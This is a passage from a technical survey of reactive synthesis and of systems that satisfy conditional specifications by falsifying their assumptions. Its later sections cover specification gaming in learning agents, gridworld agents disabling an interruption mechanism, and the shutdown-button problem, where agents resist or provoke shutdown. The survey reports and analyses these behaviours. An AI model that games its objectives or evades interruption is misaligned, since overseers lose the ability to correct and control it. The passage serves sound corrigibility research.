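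A more careful tool solves the implication and returns an agent that goes to the origin after a fault. That agent meets G but makes A false, which the definition was supposed to prevent. The definition still allows this because the fault came from an environment outside the set. However, the students included the fault signal because they expected faults.

The consequences would be worse in a longer task. An agent that also had to deliver cargo could stop delivering after the first fault, because no environment in the set ever produces a fault. This agent would be open to criticism under both the step-by-step semantics and the four goals of Bloem and colleagues, but not under the definition based on the set of strategies.

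D'Ippolito and colleagues' condition catches the mistake because it applies to every state, while consistency applies only to the start of the game. After a fault report, the environment can no longer keep A if the agent can go to the origin, so the assumption isn't compatible. The students' correction lets the fault disappear one step after the robot arrives. It passes both tests, and the set then includes environments that report faults.

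The abstract definition also allows an engineer to choose the set of environment strategies directly, without deriving it from a formula that the environment must enforce. For the maze, the set could contain strategies in which the other robot drives towards its next corner whenever the way is free. A controlled robot that blocked the other robot forever would then miss its own goal, even though the other robot cannot guarantee that it will reach its corners. But the engineer would need to know something about how the other robot drives, and Majumdar and colleagues had used a liveness assumption because they didn't want to rely on such knowledge. Aminof and colleagues mention logics such as CTL\*, which can describe sets of strategies, but leave their use to future work.

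Under this definition, an agent can no longer succeed by falsifying its assumptions, and the difficulty shifts to choosing the set of environments. This is still progress because an engineer can check whether the set is empty before synthesis, although no test can establish whether it contains the environment the agent will meet.

### Agents that cannot guarantee their goal

Even with a well-chosen set of environments, an agent may have no strategy that achieves its goal against all of them. Faella (2009) argued that the agent should still act sensibly, because the environment may not be hostile, and proposed admissible strategies, which no other strategy dominates. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) combines this idea with assumptions expressed as sets of environment strategies.

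In their definition, one agent strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment in the set where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy dominates it. This differs from D'Ippolito and colleagues' "best effort", which concerns the environment's assumptions rather than the agent's goal. Best-effort strategies always exist, and if the agent can guarantee its goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it.

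Dominance also connects this idea to the search for weak assumptions. For each strategy, *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) considers the set of all input sequences on which the strategy meets the specification. This set is the weakest assumption under which the strategy is correct. Another strategy that succeeds on all these sequences and some others dominates the first and needs a weaker assumption.

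*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes what a best-effort strategy does after any history:

- If the agent can now guarantee the goal, the strategy guarantees it.
- If the goal depends on what the environment does, the strategy achieves it when the environment cooperates.
- If the goal has become impossible, the strategy may choose any available action.

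An agent that cannot guarantee its goal at the start may be able to later if the environment makes a favorable move, and a best-effort strategy must then guarantee the goal.

### Why the implication fails here

Solving the implication gives a correct strategy when the agent can guarantee its goal, but Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin show that it does not work for best effort. In their example, the Star Wars droid C-3PO must load boxes at a space port, at most 30 kilograms per step. The port dismantles the droid if it stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before the loading is finished. If C-3PO sees Luke Skywalker, a rescue follows two steps later. These rules are the assumption, and C-3PO's goal is to avoid being dismantled before the rescue.

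C-3PO can't guarantee this, since the ship may leave at any time. Under the rules, its best effort is to keep loading while boxes are waiting, unless the ship has to leave or Skywalker has already appeared. Stopping would only ensure that the port dismantles it.

Suppose the goal is "if the port follows the rules, then C-3PO survives until the rescue", and we compare strategies against every possible port. One port starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If C-3PO loads nothing, this port breaks the rules by leaving it alone, so the implication is true. If C-3PO loads anything, the port follows the rules by announcing the ship's departure and dismantling the droid, so the implication is false. Idling therefore succeeds against this port and loading doesn't, so no strategy that starts by loading can dominate one that starts by idling.

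Some idle strategy is therefore best-effort for the implication, even though it loses every run that follows the rules when boxes are waiting at the start. C-3PO doesn't force the port to break a rule, but a run in which the port breaks one still counts as a success for C-3PO's strategy. If the assumption is a set of port strategies instead, the set excludes this port, so the run no longer counts.

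### The cost of doing one's best

Computing a best-effort strategy for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. A direct translation into a logic about strategies had given only a quadruply exponential upper bound. The method of Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin solves several games on the same set of positions:

1. Build automata for "not A", "if A then G" and "A and G", and combine them into one game.
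2. Find the positions from which the agent can enforce "if A then G", with a strategy that does so.
3. Find the positions from which the environment can enforce A, and exclude environment moves that would give up this ability.
4. In the remaining game, find a strategy with which the agent achieves "A and G" if the environment cooperates.
5. Follow the strategy from step 2 wherever it wins, and the one from step 4 everywhere else.

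If the agent can force A to fail from some position, it can also enforce the implication there, so step 5 uses the strategy from step 2. Play never reaches such a position in an environment that satisfies A whatever the agent does. It might reach one in a real environment without that guarantee, as with the engine fault, and the agent could then make A fail. A best-effort strategy for the goal therefore doesn't protect an environment that the engineer left out of the set.

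For tasks that end, researchers often use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. The worst-case complexity is the same as for LTL, but the method needs only ordinary finite automata and simple graph searches, so it is easier to implement.

Later work allows multiple goals. In an example from *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the environment's choice determines whether a robot can guarantee visits to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. The paper's *max-observation* synthesis lets the robot observe that choice before settling on its objectives, and engineers can give the objectives different weights.

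*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) applies best-effort strategies to several agents that each have a goal. In one setting, each agent assumes that the others make their best effort towards their own goals, under the same assumption about everyone else, so the engineer doesn't write the assumptions. To compute each agent's set of best-effort strategies, a tool starts with all strategies, removes the dominated ones for each agent, and repeats the comparison with those that remain until nothing changes.

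## Two components that each have a specification

When a component's environment is another component with its own specification, a controller that makes an assumption fail breaks part of its own system. Bloem and colleagues compare methods for this case on an example with two processes, P₁ and P₂. At every step P₁ sets an output o₁ and P₂ sets an output o₂, and each process can read the other's output. Their specifications are:

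> φ₁: always eventually o₁, and always (if o₁, then next not o₁)
>
> φ₂: always (o₁ if and only if next o₂)

P₁ has to raise o₁ infinitely often but never at two successive steps. P₂ has to copy o₁ with a delay of one step. In a stricter version of the example, φ₂ has a second part:

> always (if not o₂, then next o₂)

This part forbids o₂ from being false at two successive steps. We assume that o₂ starts out true, so that the rule has no effect before the copying begins. Since o₂ copies o₁, the rule holds only if o₁ is also never false at two successive steps. Both specifications then hold only if o₁ alternates between true and false.

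Suppose a tool builds each process separately, using the plain implication with the other process's specification as the assumption. In the stricter version, P₁ may keep o₁ false forever, which violates φ₁ but also makes φ₂ impossible to satisfy. Both implications are then true and neither specification holds, as with Jonsson and Tsay's two components.

In the basic version, P₁ can't satisfy its implication this way, because P₂ can copy an output that is always false. φ₂ would then hold and P₁'s implication would fail.

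### Assume-guarantee synthesis

One repair is to build both processes at once and require φ₁ and φ₂ together, but P₂ may then depend on the timing of that particular P₁. A tool might return a P₁ that raises o₁ at the first step and every third step after that, and a P₂ that raises o₂ one step later each time. This P₂ can count steps without reading o₁. If an engineer later replaces P₁ with a process that raises o₁ at every second step, the new P₁ satisfies φ₁, but P₂ no longer satisfies φ₂.

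Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) proposed assume-guarantee synthesis to avoid such fragile pairs. It looks for two processes that meet these conditions:

1. Running together, they satisfy both specifications.
2. P₁ satisfies "if φ₂ then φ₁" with any partner, and P₂ satisfies "if φ₁ then φ₂" with any partner.

The first condition excludes the pair in which neither specification holds. The second excludes the P₂ that counts steps, because φ₂ has to hold with every partner that satisfies φ₁. A P₂ that reads and copies o₁ meets this condition. P₁ can be any process that satisfies φ₁, since P₂ cannot affect whether φ₁ holds.

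Chatterjee and Henzinger's main example is mutual exclusion, in which two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time. Their algorithm produced Peterson's protocol, a standard solution, from the requirements alone.

The stricter version has no assume-guarantee solution, although a P₁ that alternates and a P₂ that copies would satisfy both specifications. A P₁ that raises o₁ only at every third step also satisfies φ₁, but φ₂ then fails whatever P₂ does. P₂ therefore can't satisfy "if φ₁ then φ₂" with every partner.

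### Solutions that rest on a threat

P₂ could still satisfy the implication with that partner if it could make φ₁ false. Suppose that φ₁ also required o₂ to be true infinitely often. P₂ could then copy o₁ for as long as o₁ alternates and keep o₂ false forever after the first gap. The implication would be true either way, because both specifications hold if P₁ alternates and both fail if it leaves gaps. The stricter version would now have an assume-guarantee solution, but only because P₂ could falsify its assumption.

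*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) gives a more realistic case with a scheduler and a device driver. The driver must request each of two tasks infinitely often, but it may not repeat a request until the scheduler has run that task. The client of the arbiter that never grants has the same requirement. After a request, the scheduler must run task 1 on its first or second turn and task 2 on exactly its second turn, and it may never run both at once.

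The following pair is an assume-guarantee solution. The driver requests task 1, and the scheduler runs it at once. The driver then requests task 2, and the scheduler waits one turn before running it. They repeat this sequence forever. If the driver departs from it, the scheduler never runs anything again. If the scheduler departs from it, the driver requests both tasks at every turn.

A driver that requests task 2 first doesn't violate its specification, but it gets no service from then on. The scheduler is still correct, because a driver without service can't satisfy its own specification. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore ensures cooperation only while both components follow the agreed run. Once one departs from it, the method allows a component to make its assumption about the other fail, just as the plain implication does.

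### Rational synthesis

A component that acts to satisfy its own specification will not use many of the strategies available to it. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) uses this to restrict what the environment may do. The method produces a strategy for the system and proposes one to each component in the environment. The proposed strategies must be stable in a sense the engineer chooses. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, no component that fails its specification could satisfy it by changing only its own strategy.

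Applied to the stricter version, the result depends on which process is the system:

- If P₁ is the system, it may raise o₁ at every third step. φ₁ holds, φ₂ fails, and the pair is still a Nash equilibrium, because no other strategy for P₂ would satisfy φ₂ with this P₁.
- If P₂ is the system, the method can propose that P₁ alternate. This is also an equilibrium, and both specifications hold. But P₁ would satisfy φ₁ just as well by raising o₁ at every third step, so nothing except the proposal keeps it alternating.

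The first case is possible because an equilibrium rules out only failures that the failing component could fix alone. Only P₁ can fix the failure of φ₂, and P₁'s own specification is already met.

Requiring the equilibrium to be *subgame-perfect*, meaning that it remains stable after every possible history, doesn't help here. If P₁ keeps raising o₁ at every third step, P₂ has no better strategy at any point.

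Brenguier and colleagues include in their comparison a universal version of the method, which requires the system to succeed with every stable response of the environment. This stricter version has no solution when P₂ is the system, because leaving gaps is one of P₁'s stable responses.

Nash equilibria exist in almost every game but, as *Rational Synthesis* acknowledges, they guarantee nothing once another player departs from its assigned strategy. Bloem and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for modular design, where an engineer should be able to replace one component without rebuilding the others.

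### Assuming only that the other component is sensible

Assume-admissible synthesis doesn't assign a strategy to the other component. It assumes only that the component plays an admissible strategy, one that no other strategy dominates with respect to the component's own specification. The method looks for a strategy for each component that meets two conditions:

1. The strategy is admissible for the component's own specification.
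2. It satisfies that specification against every combination of admissible strategies of the others.

Brenguier and colleagues prove that components with such strategies always satisfy all their specifications. This result requires the first condition, because without it two components might each use an inadmissible strategy that is guaranteed to succeed only with admissible partners. Neither would then be guaranteed to meet its specification.

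To find admissible strategies, their algorithm gives each position in the game a value for each component. The value is 1 if the component can satisfy its specification from there whatever the others do, −1 if its specification can no longer hold, and 0 if the outcome depends on the others. An admissible strategy never moves to a position with a lower value. Repeating a request too early lowers the driver's value from 0 to −1, so no admissible driver does this.

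By their analysis, the admissible drivers are exactly those that wait for service before repeating a request and always request again after being served. A scheduler that stops working after a departure from the agreed sequence fails its specification with some of these drivers. One that succeeds with all of them runs task 1 immediately if both requests arrive together, so that its next turn is free for task 2.

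This also excludes the arbiter that never grants a request. Admissible strategies always exist in the games that Brenguier and colleagues study, even for a client that needs the arbiter's help to keep its assumptions. A client that makes one request and waits can be admissible, so an arbiter that ignores the request fails.

The method also lets separate teams choose their strategies independently. Any suitable scheduler works with any suitable driver, and the scheduler still satisfies its specification if the driver's team switches to another admissible strategy. Assume-guarantee synthesis and the equilibrium methods lack this property, because their strategies may work only in the pairs the tool produced.

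In the basic version of the two-process example, P₁ can satisfy φ₁ alone, so its admissible strategies are exactly those that satisfy φ₁. P₂ can satisfy φ₂ alone by copying P₁, so it must do so however P₁ behaves. This requirement is stricter than the one in assume-guarantee synthesis, which would let P₂ stop copying if a fault made P₁ raise o₁ twice in a row.

The stricter version again has no solution. Raising o₁ at every third step satisfies φ₁ against every partner, so it is an admissible strategy for P₁, but no P₂ can satisfy φ₂ with it. Assuming that P₁ plays an admissible strategy does not help, because P₁ can satisfy φ₁ without alternating.

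For specifications that require a component to visit certain states infinitely often, the method takes polynomial time in the size of the game. For Muller conditions, which can restrict the whole set of states visited infinitely often, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Brenguier and colleagues assume that components take turns, but *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to components that move at the same time by reducing the problem to a two-player game with imperfect information.

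### Working out what the other component must do

For the stricter version, P₁ needs an obligation that isn't in φ₁. Such obligations are the subject of Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*. Their algorithm takes one component's specification and computes an assumption about the other component, which an engineer can then add to the other component's specification. The assumption has to be:

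- *Sufficient*: if the other component keeps the assumption, the first can satisfy its specification from every position where the two could satisfy it by cooperating.
- *Implementable*: from every position, the other component can keep the assumption whatever the first one does.
- *Permissive*: every run that satisfies the first component's specification also satisfies the assumption.

The first two requirements resemble those that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann set in 2008, and the second prevents assumption falsification. The third is new, and the stricter version of the assumption shows why it matters. In that version, P₂ assumes that P₁ keeps o₁ true at every step. This is sufficient, because P₂ could copy o₁ and o₂ would have no gaps, and implementable, because P₁ sets o₁. But φ₁ does not allow o₁ to be true twice in a row, so P₁ couldn't satisfy both φ₁ and the assumption. The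 assumption is not permissive, because it excludes the runs in which o₁ alternates, even though φ₂ holds in them.

The assumption that o₁ is never false twice in a row passes all three tests. P₁ can satisfy both this assumption and φ₁ by alternating o₁, and P₂ can then satisfy φ₂ by copying.

The algorithm builds every assumption from a few templates, each of which restricts individual moves of the other component. The table shows the templates on variants of φ₂. In each row, P₂ has to copy o₁ and meet one further requirement.

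| Further requirement in φ₂ | What P₁ has to do | Template |
|---|---|---|
| o₂ is never false twice in a row | never leave o₁ false for a second step | unsafe edges: moves it may never make |
| o₂ is false twice in a row only finitely often | leave o₁ false for a second step only finitely often | co-live edges: moves it must eventually stop making |
| o₂ is true infinitely often | raise o₁ infinitely often | live group: moves of which it must keep making at least one, if it keeps having the opportunity |
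| if P₁ sends *urgent* infinitely often, o₂ is true infinitely often | raise o₁ infinitely often if it keeps sending *urgent* | conditional live group: a live group that applies only if certain positions recur |

A live group requires one of several moves without specifying which. The method from 2008 requires individual moves, so if either of two moves would be enough, it may require one that the other component's goal rules out.

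### How the algorithm finds the templates

The algorithm works on a parity game, into which a tool can translate any LTL specification. Each position has a number, and a run satisfies the specification if the largest number that recurs forever is even. Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis that develops this work further, describes the computation:

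1. Find the positions from which the two components could satisfy the specification by cooperating. Mark every move by which the other component would leave them as unsafe, and discard the remaining positions.
2. Take the largest number left in the game. If it is odd, find the positions from which the components can succeed without visiting it. The run may visit the others only finitely often, so the other component's moves that keep leading back to them become co-live edges.
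3. If the number is even, find the positions from which the components can visit it infinitely often by cooperating. For each smaller odd number, add a conditional live group: if that odd number keeps recurring, the other component must keep helping the run towards a larger even one.
4. Remove the positions already dealt with and continue with the next number.

In step 3, the algorithm relies on the other component only where the first component can't make progress alone. Starting from the target positions, it first adds all positions from which the first component can force the run to the target. It then finds positions from which the other component could move into this set. It makes those moves a live group, adds their starting positions to the set, and continues the search from the larger set.

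The stricter version needs only the first step. Once o₁ has been false twice in a row, φ₂ can't hold even with full cooperation, so the algorithm marks as unsafe the move that leaves o₁ false for a second step.

The computation takes on the order of n⁴ steps for a game with n positions. Finding the smallest set of single live moves, as the 2008 method does, is NP-hard. Giving up minimality for permissiveness made the problem easier for Anand and colleagues, because their algorithm mostly has to determine what the components can achieve together.

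The templates also avoid the problem that the engine fault revealed with assumptions defined as sets of strategies. Nayak proves that any run satisfying an assumption built by the algorithm can be produced by an environment strategy that always satisfies that assumption. A strategy that wins against all such environments therefore also satisfies the plain implication.

### Comparison with an earlier tool

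Anand and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool called SImPA and compared it with GIST, which uses the method from 2008. The original GIST was no longer available, so they wrote their own version. They ran the comparison on 230 parity games from the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, a competition for synthesis tools, with a limit of one hour per game.

| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
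| Mean time without timeouts | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 59 |
| Games for which it found no assumption | 0 | 20 |
| Games on which it was faster | 230 | 0 |

GIST's 20 failures occur because it can express only unsafe moves and single live moves, not because it is too slow. Some games have no sufficient assumption of that form. For instance, a game where the other component must eventually stop making a certain move requires a co-live edge.

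They also tried an arbiter with two clients, for which no controller exists unless the clients behave suitably. SImPA computed an assumption in 0.01 seconds, while GIST took 6.44 seconds to compute one that was not permissive. SImPA's assumption was also less restrictive than the one engineers usually write by hand. While one client waits and the other holds the resource, the handwritten assumption specifies how the clients must set their requests. SImPA's assumption requires only that, if this situation keeps recurring, the clients eventually make a move that lets the arbiter proceed.

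### Contracts between components

When several components need something from each other, adding an assumption to one specification may affect what that component needs from the rest. Nayak's thesis handles this with a negotiation in which every component computes an assumption about the others. The contract for component *p* then has the form:

> Ψₚ and (if Ψ₋ₚ then Φₚ)

Here Φₚ is the component's own specification, Ψₚ contains what the others need from it, and Ψ₋ₚ contains what it needs from them. The algorithm checks whether each component can satisfy its contract whatever the others do. If one can't, the algorithm strengthens the assumptions and tries again.

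In the stricter version, P₂ needs P₁ never to leave o₁ false twice in a row, and P₁ needs nothing from P₂. P₁'s contract is φ₁ plus this restriction, and P₁ satisfies it by alternating. P₂'s contract is "if o₁ is never false twice in a row, then φ₂", which P₂ satisfies by copying, and the negotiation ends after one round.

The contract still contains an implication, but a component can't satisfy the implication by making the other components violate their assumptions, because the components that each assumption restricts can implement it. For example, P₂ can't make P₁ leave a gap.

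Nayak also treats the case in which each component's first aim is to satisfy its own specification and its second is to make the others fail. The algorithm then computes how each component has to restrict itself to satisfy its own specification, and the others may rely only on those restrictions. P₁ restricts itself to φ₁, which allows gaps, so P₂ can't satisfy its contract. The stricter version has no contract of this kind, for the same reason it has no assume-guarantee solution.

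Where such a contract exists, it can replace a threat. In one game from the thesis, either of two players can move to a position where both fail. In one equilibrium, each player follows a fixed route and makes that move as soon as the other leaves its route, so even a harmless departure makes both fail. The contract forbids only the moves to that position. Each player can then choose any strategy that reaches its own goal, without knowing which one the other has chosen.

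For cooperative components that satisfy parity specifications, the negotiation algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a contract whenever one exists. For self-interested components, any contract it finds is correct, but the algorithm may never stop.

The other component can also be a person. In Nayak's demonstration, a robot arm and a human take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to ensure that, infinitely often, most cells are full and no two full cells are adjacent, while the human wants to build a diagonal and doesn't tell the robot. The robot adapts to the human for as long as the contract allows. If the human's moves break the assumptions and the robot can't make progress by adapting, it suggests a move, such as removing a particular block. Its guarantee depends on the human eventually following such suggestions.

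### Instructions for the environment

In *Synthesis with Guided Environments* (Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2025), the system gives its environment instructions from the start. The environment sets some of the specification's outputs, called *guided* outputs, by running a small program it receives from the system. The program can use inputs that the system can't see. For example, a sign in a clinic can send patients to the first floor for a vaccine and to the second for the pharmacy, so they get to the right place without telling anyone why they came.

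Suppose that P₂ can't read o₁ in the basic version of the two-process example. Ordinary synthesis then fails because P₂ has no access to the value it must copy. With guidance, P₂ can instruct the environment to store the current value of o₁ and set o₂ to that value at the next step, which requires the environment to have one bit of memory.

Kupferman and Leshkowitz distinguish guidance from making assumptions about the environment or collaborating with it. The environment follows instructions for the guided outputs, but its inputs are unrestricted, and the system has to succeed with all of them. Guidance therefore doesn't solve the stricter version, where P₁ could still leave o₁ false for two steps. The system also can't make the instructions impossible to follow, because a program specifies a value for every input the environment might see.

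Synthesis with guidance for LTL specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, if the engineer sets a limit on the environment's memory. Without such a limit, the known upper bound is triply exponential.

### What P₂ can rely on

The methods make different assumptions about P₁, so they also differ in how P₂ must behave when P₁ is faulty. The last column of the table is for the basic version, where P₂ could always keep copying.

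| Method | What P₂ relies on | Stricter version | Must P₂ go on copying if P₁ violates φ₁? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building both at once | P₁ is exactly the process built with it | solved | no |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | P₁ satisfies φ₁ | no solution | no |
| Rational synthesis with Nash equilibria | P₁ uses the strategy proposed to it | solved, but φ₂ may fail if P₁ is the system | no |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | P₁ plays an admissible strategy for φ₁ | no solution | yes |
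| Cooperative contracts | P₁ accepts further restrictions | solved | yes |
| Guided environments | the environment follows instructions for o₂ | no solution | yes |

Cooperative contracts are the only method in the table that solves the stricter version and still lets an engineer replace P₁ with any other process that satisfies its contract. They require someone with the authority to change P₁'s specification. If P₁ comes from another company and its engineers have promised only φ₁, P₂'s engineers can't assume that o₁ will alternate and have to weaken φ₂ instead.

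## Learning agents and language models that exploit a condition in their objective

A synthesis tool starts from a complete description of the game and returns a controller only if that controller wins every play. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no such description. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually settles on a *policy*, a way of choosing actions that earns more reward. If the reward leaves out part of what the designer wanted, the policy may leave it out too. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected such cases and called them *specification gaming*, satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) cites an early case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator and one resulting design used the tracks of a circuit board as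 a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

Assumption falsification is specification gaming in this broad sense. It differs from other specification gaming because the objective contains a condition, and the system benefits from controlling whether that condition holds. A learning agent can be in the same position if its reward depends on a condition or if it has a shutdown button, and so can a language model that must prove its programs correct.

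### A reward for "if A then G"

Take an invented example. A warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of a shift if the following holds, and 0 otherwise:

> if the loading door stays open all shift, then every parcel reaches the lorry

The robot can leave the door alone and deliver the parcels, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or it can park in front of the door's sensor so that the door closes, which works with probability 0.95 but leaves some parcels undelivered. Either plan earns a reward of 1 if it works. If it fails, the door is open and parcels are missing, so the reward is 0. The expected rewards are therefore 0.7 and 0.95, and an agent that maximizes expected reward closes the door.

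A synthesis tool would reject both plans, because either can fail. If both were certain to work, the tool would rate them equally and return whichever its algorithm found first or could build with fewer states. The learning agent compares probabilities, so it prefers one plan, and this preference grows as the deliveries get harder.

A learning agent doesn't need certainty, so it can also use some objectives that are useless for synthesis. No controller could guarantee "A and G" in the maze or for the flight stabilizer, but a designer can still reward the robot for it. The table also extends a proposal by Bloem and colleagues by using their cooperative values as a learner's reward (1 if the assumptions and guarantees both hold, 0.75 if only the guarantees hold, 0.25 if only the assumptions hold, and 0 if neither holds).

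| Reward based on | Leave the door alone | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| "if A then G" | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| "A and G" | 0.7 | 0 |
| cooperative values | 0.775 | 0.0125 |

Both alternatives make the robot leave the door alone. But with the reward for "A and G", the robot can't get any reward for the rest of the shift if someone else closes the door, so it has no reason to take the parcels out by a side entrance. The cooperative values still give it a reward of 0.75 for doing so.

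In synthesis only the order of these values matters, but for a learner their size matters too. Suppose the robot can close the door and still deliver everything through the side entrance, again with probability 0.95. This plan is worth 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, less than the 0.775 for leaving the door alone. If the chance of delivering through the open door fell from 0.7 to 0.6, leaving it alone would be worth 0.7, and the robot would close the door.

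### An agent that never incurs an obligation

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, documents a related behaviour in agents trained on temporal-logic formulas. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Two squares carry the labels *act* and *reset*, and the formula for finite runs is:

> eventually goal, and always not hole, and always (if act, then eventually reset)

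One route to the goal passes through *act* and later through *reset*. Another avoids *act*, so the formula's last clause never requires anything. Both routes take eight moves, satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task reward.

To tell the two routes apart, Bacchiani checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible, which would reduce the last clause to "always not act". Only the second route passes this test, so it satisfies the clause vacuously. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that pass.

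Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The ordinary task reward didn't depend on the formula. The sparse reward was given only at the end of a run that satisfied the whole formula. The shaped reward also gave agents credit for getting closer to satisfying it, without changing which policies are best. With the sparse reward, 44 of the 50 agents were more vacuous than comparable agents, by 0.237 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with the shaped reward were less vacuous than comparable agents, by 0.165 on average. For the task reward, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

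Both routes give the same reward, so the agents didn't avoid *act* to get a higher one. Bacchiani proves that any policy certain to satisfy the formula is optimal under both the sparse and the shaped reward. The details of training therefore determine which of these policies an agent learns, much as the search order of a synthesis algorithm determines which winning strategy it returns. The comparison with synthesis is this report's inference. Bacchiani instead compares the behavior to vacuity in formal verification, where "every request eventually gets a grant" is true of a run without requests. The finding about rewards comes from one small map, although Bacchiani repeated the experiment with larger and smaller rewards and with a second learning algorithm.

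These agents don't falsify an assumption about their environment, because *act* is a square that the agent chooses to enter. They are closer to the robot that never declares itself ready for the "move it" signal. The practical risk is similar, since nobody has seen what the policy does when the obligation arises. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer a policy that exercises the clause, or retrain towards one, and to add tests that force the triggering condition.

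Bacchiani also used a gridworld from DeepMind's AI safety suite in which a button disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. Of 50 agents trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed the button. Agents trained on the formula "eventually goal, and always not button pressed" never pressed it. They satisfied the formula in half of their runs, the highest rate possible given the gridworld's randomness.

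A designer who thinks it unfair to count interrupted runs as failures might instead reward the agent for satisfying "if nobody interrupts, then eventually goal". Every interrupted run would then count as a success, so an agent with a difficult route could do better by provoking an interruption.

### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues analysed the incentives around a shutdown button. Thornley summarizes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

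In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes this and acts again. The agent has two utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes. The normal utility function applies unless the programmers press the button. If they do, the shutdown utility function applies, and its value is highest if the agent shuts down. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility overall.

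Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing about it. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but either takes effort, which reduces the value of normal work to 9. The table shows the expected utilities under these invented numbers for three values of a successful shutdown.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
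|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent accepts a loss to prevent the button press if shutting down is worth too little, and to cause the press if shutting down is worth too much. In this example, it leaves the button alone only if the value of shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25, and that range narrows as the loss from interfering shrinks. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough value makes any such loss worth accepting to prevent the press, and a high enough value makes it worth accepting to cause the press. They point out that an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

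Choosing the value carefully once is not enough, because an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown may later win a lottery. Normal work is then worth much more, and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

### Utility indifference and its flaws

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Armstrong, adjusts the value continuously. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the utility after a press is:

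> shutdown utility + (expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone presses)

Both expectations depend on the agent's first action, so the agent expects the same utility after a press as without one. Each first action therefore has the value it would have if nobody pressed the button. In the table, that would be 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for either kind of interference, regardless of the value of shutting down. The agent has no reason to give up utility to change the probability of a press, and it still shuts down after one because the correction doesn't depend on its second action.

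However, the agent now plans as if the button will never be pressed, and Soares and colleagues show that this leads to strange behaviour. Suppose the agent will see a coin toss, and normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction credits the agent with the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent has arranged for this bad news to coincide with a press, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the details open.

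They consider another flaw harder to fix. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and can make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. This feature would matter only after a press, when the correction compensates the agent for any loss of shutdown utility. The agent therefore won't make the machines obey if doing so would hinder its normal work even slightly. *Human Control* (2023) similarly concludes that agents with utility indifference don't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build other agents that ignore it.

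An agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to protect it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of the technique and finds that the agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off. But the agent might find another use for the button's parts, and then even a slight benefit would be enough for it to get rid of the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recommends building the agent and the button so that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather use for its normal work.

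### How the button differs from vacuous truth

Soares and colleagues don't discuss reactive synthesis, so the comparison is again an inference. In both problems a condition determines what the system has to do, and the system can influence the condition. But when A is false, "if A then G" requires nothing at all, whereas a press of the button replaces one requirement with another:

> (if nobody presses, then G) and (if someone presses, then shut down)

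Pressing the shutdown button makes the first implication vacuously true, and the controller must then shut down to satisfy the second. A synthesis tool given this formula might still return a controller that causes a press, because shutting down is often easier than achieving G. It would have no comparable reason to return one that prevents a press. An agent resists shutdown because it values normal work more than shutting down, and a formula that is only true or false can't express this difference in value.

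Requiring a non-conflicting strategy would solve part of the problem. If "nobody presses" is an assumption and the environment controls the coin, the requirement rules out the arm, because every continuation after tails includes a press. It doesn't rule out an agent that blocks the button, since blocking keeps the assumption true. To rule that out, the designer would also have to require that a press always remains possible.

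### Contracts that language models write for themselves

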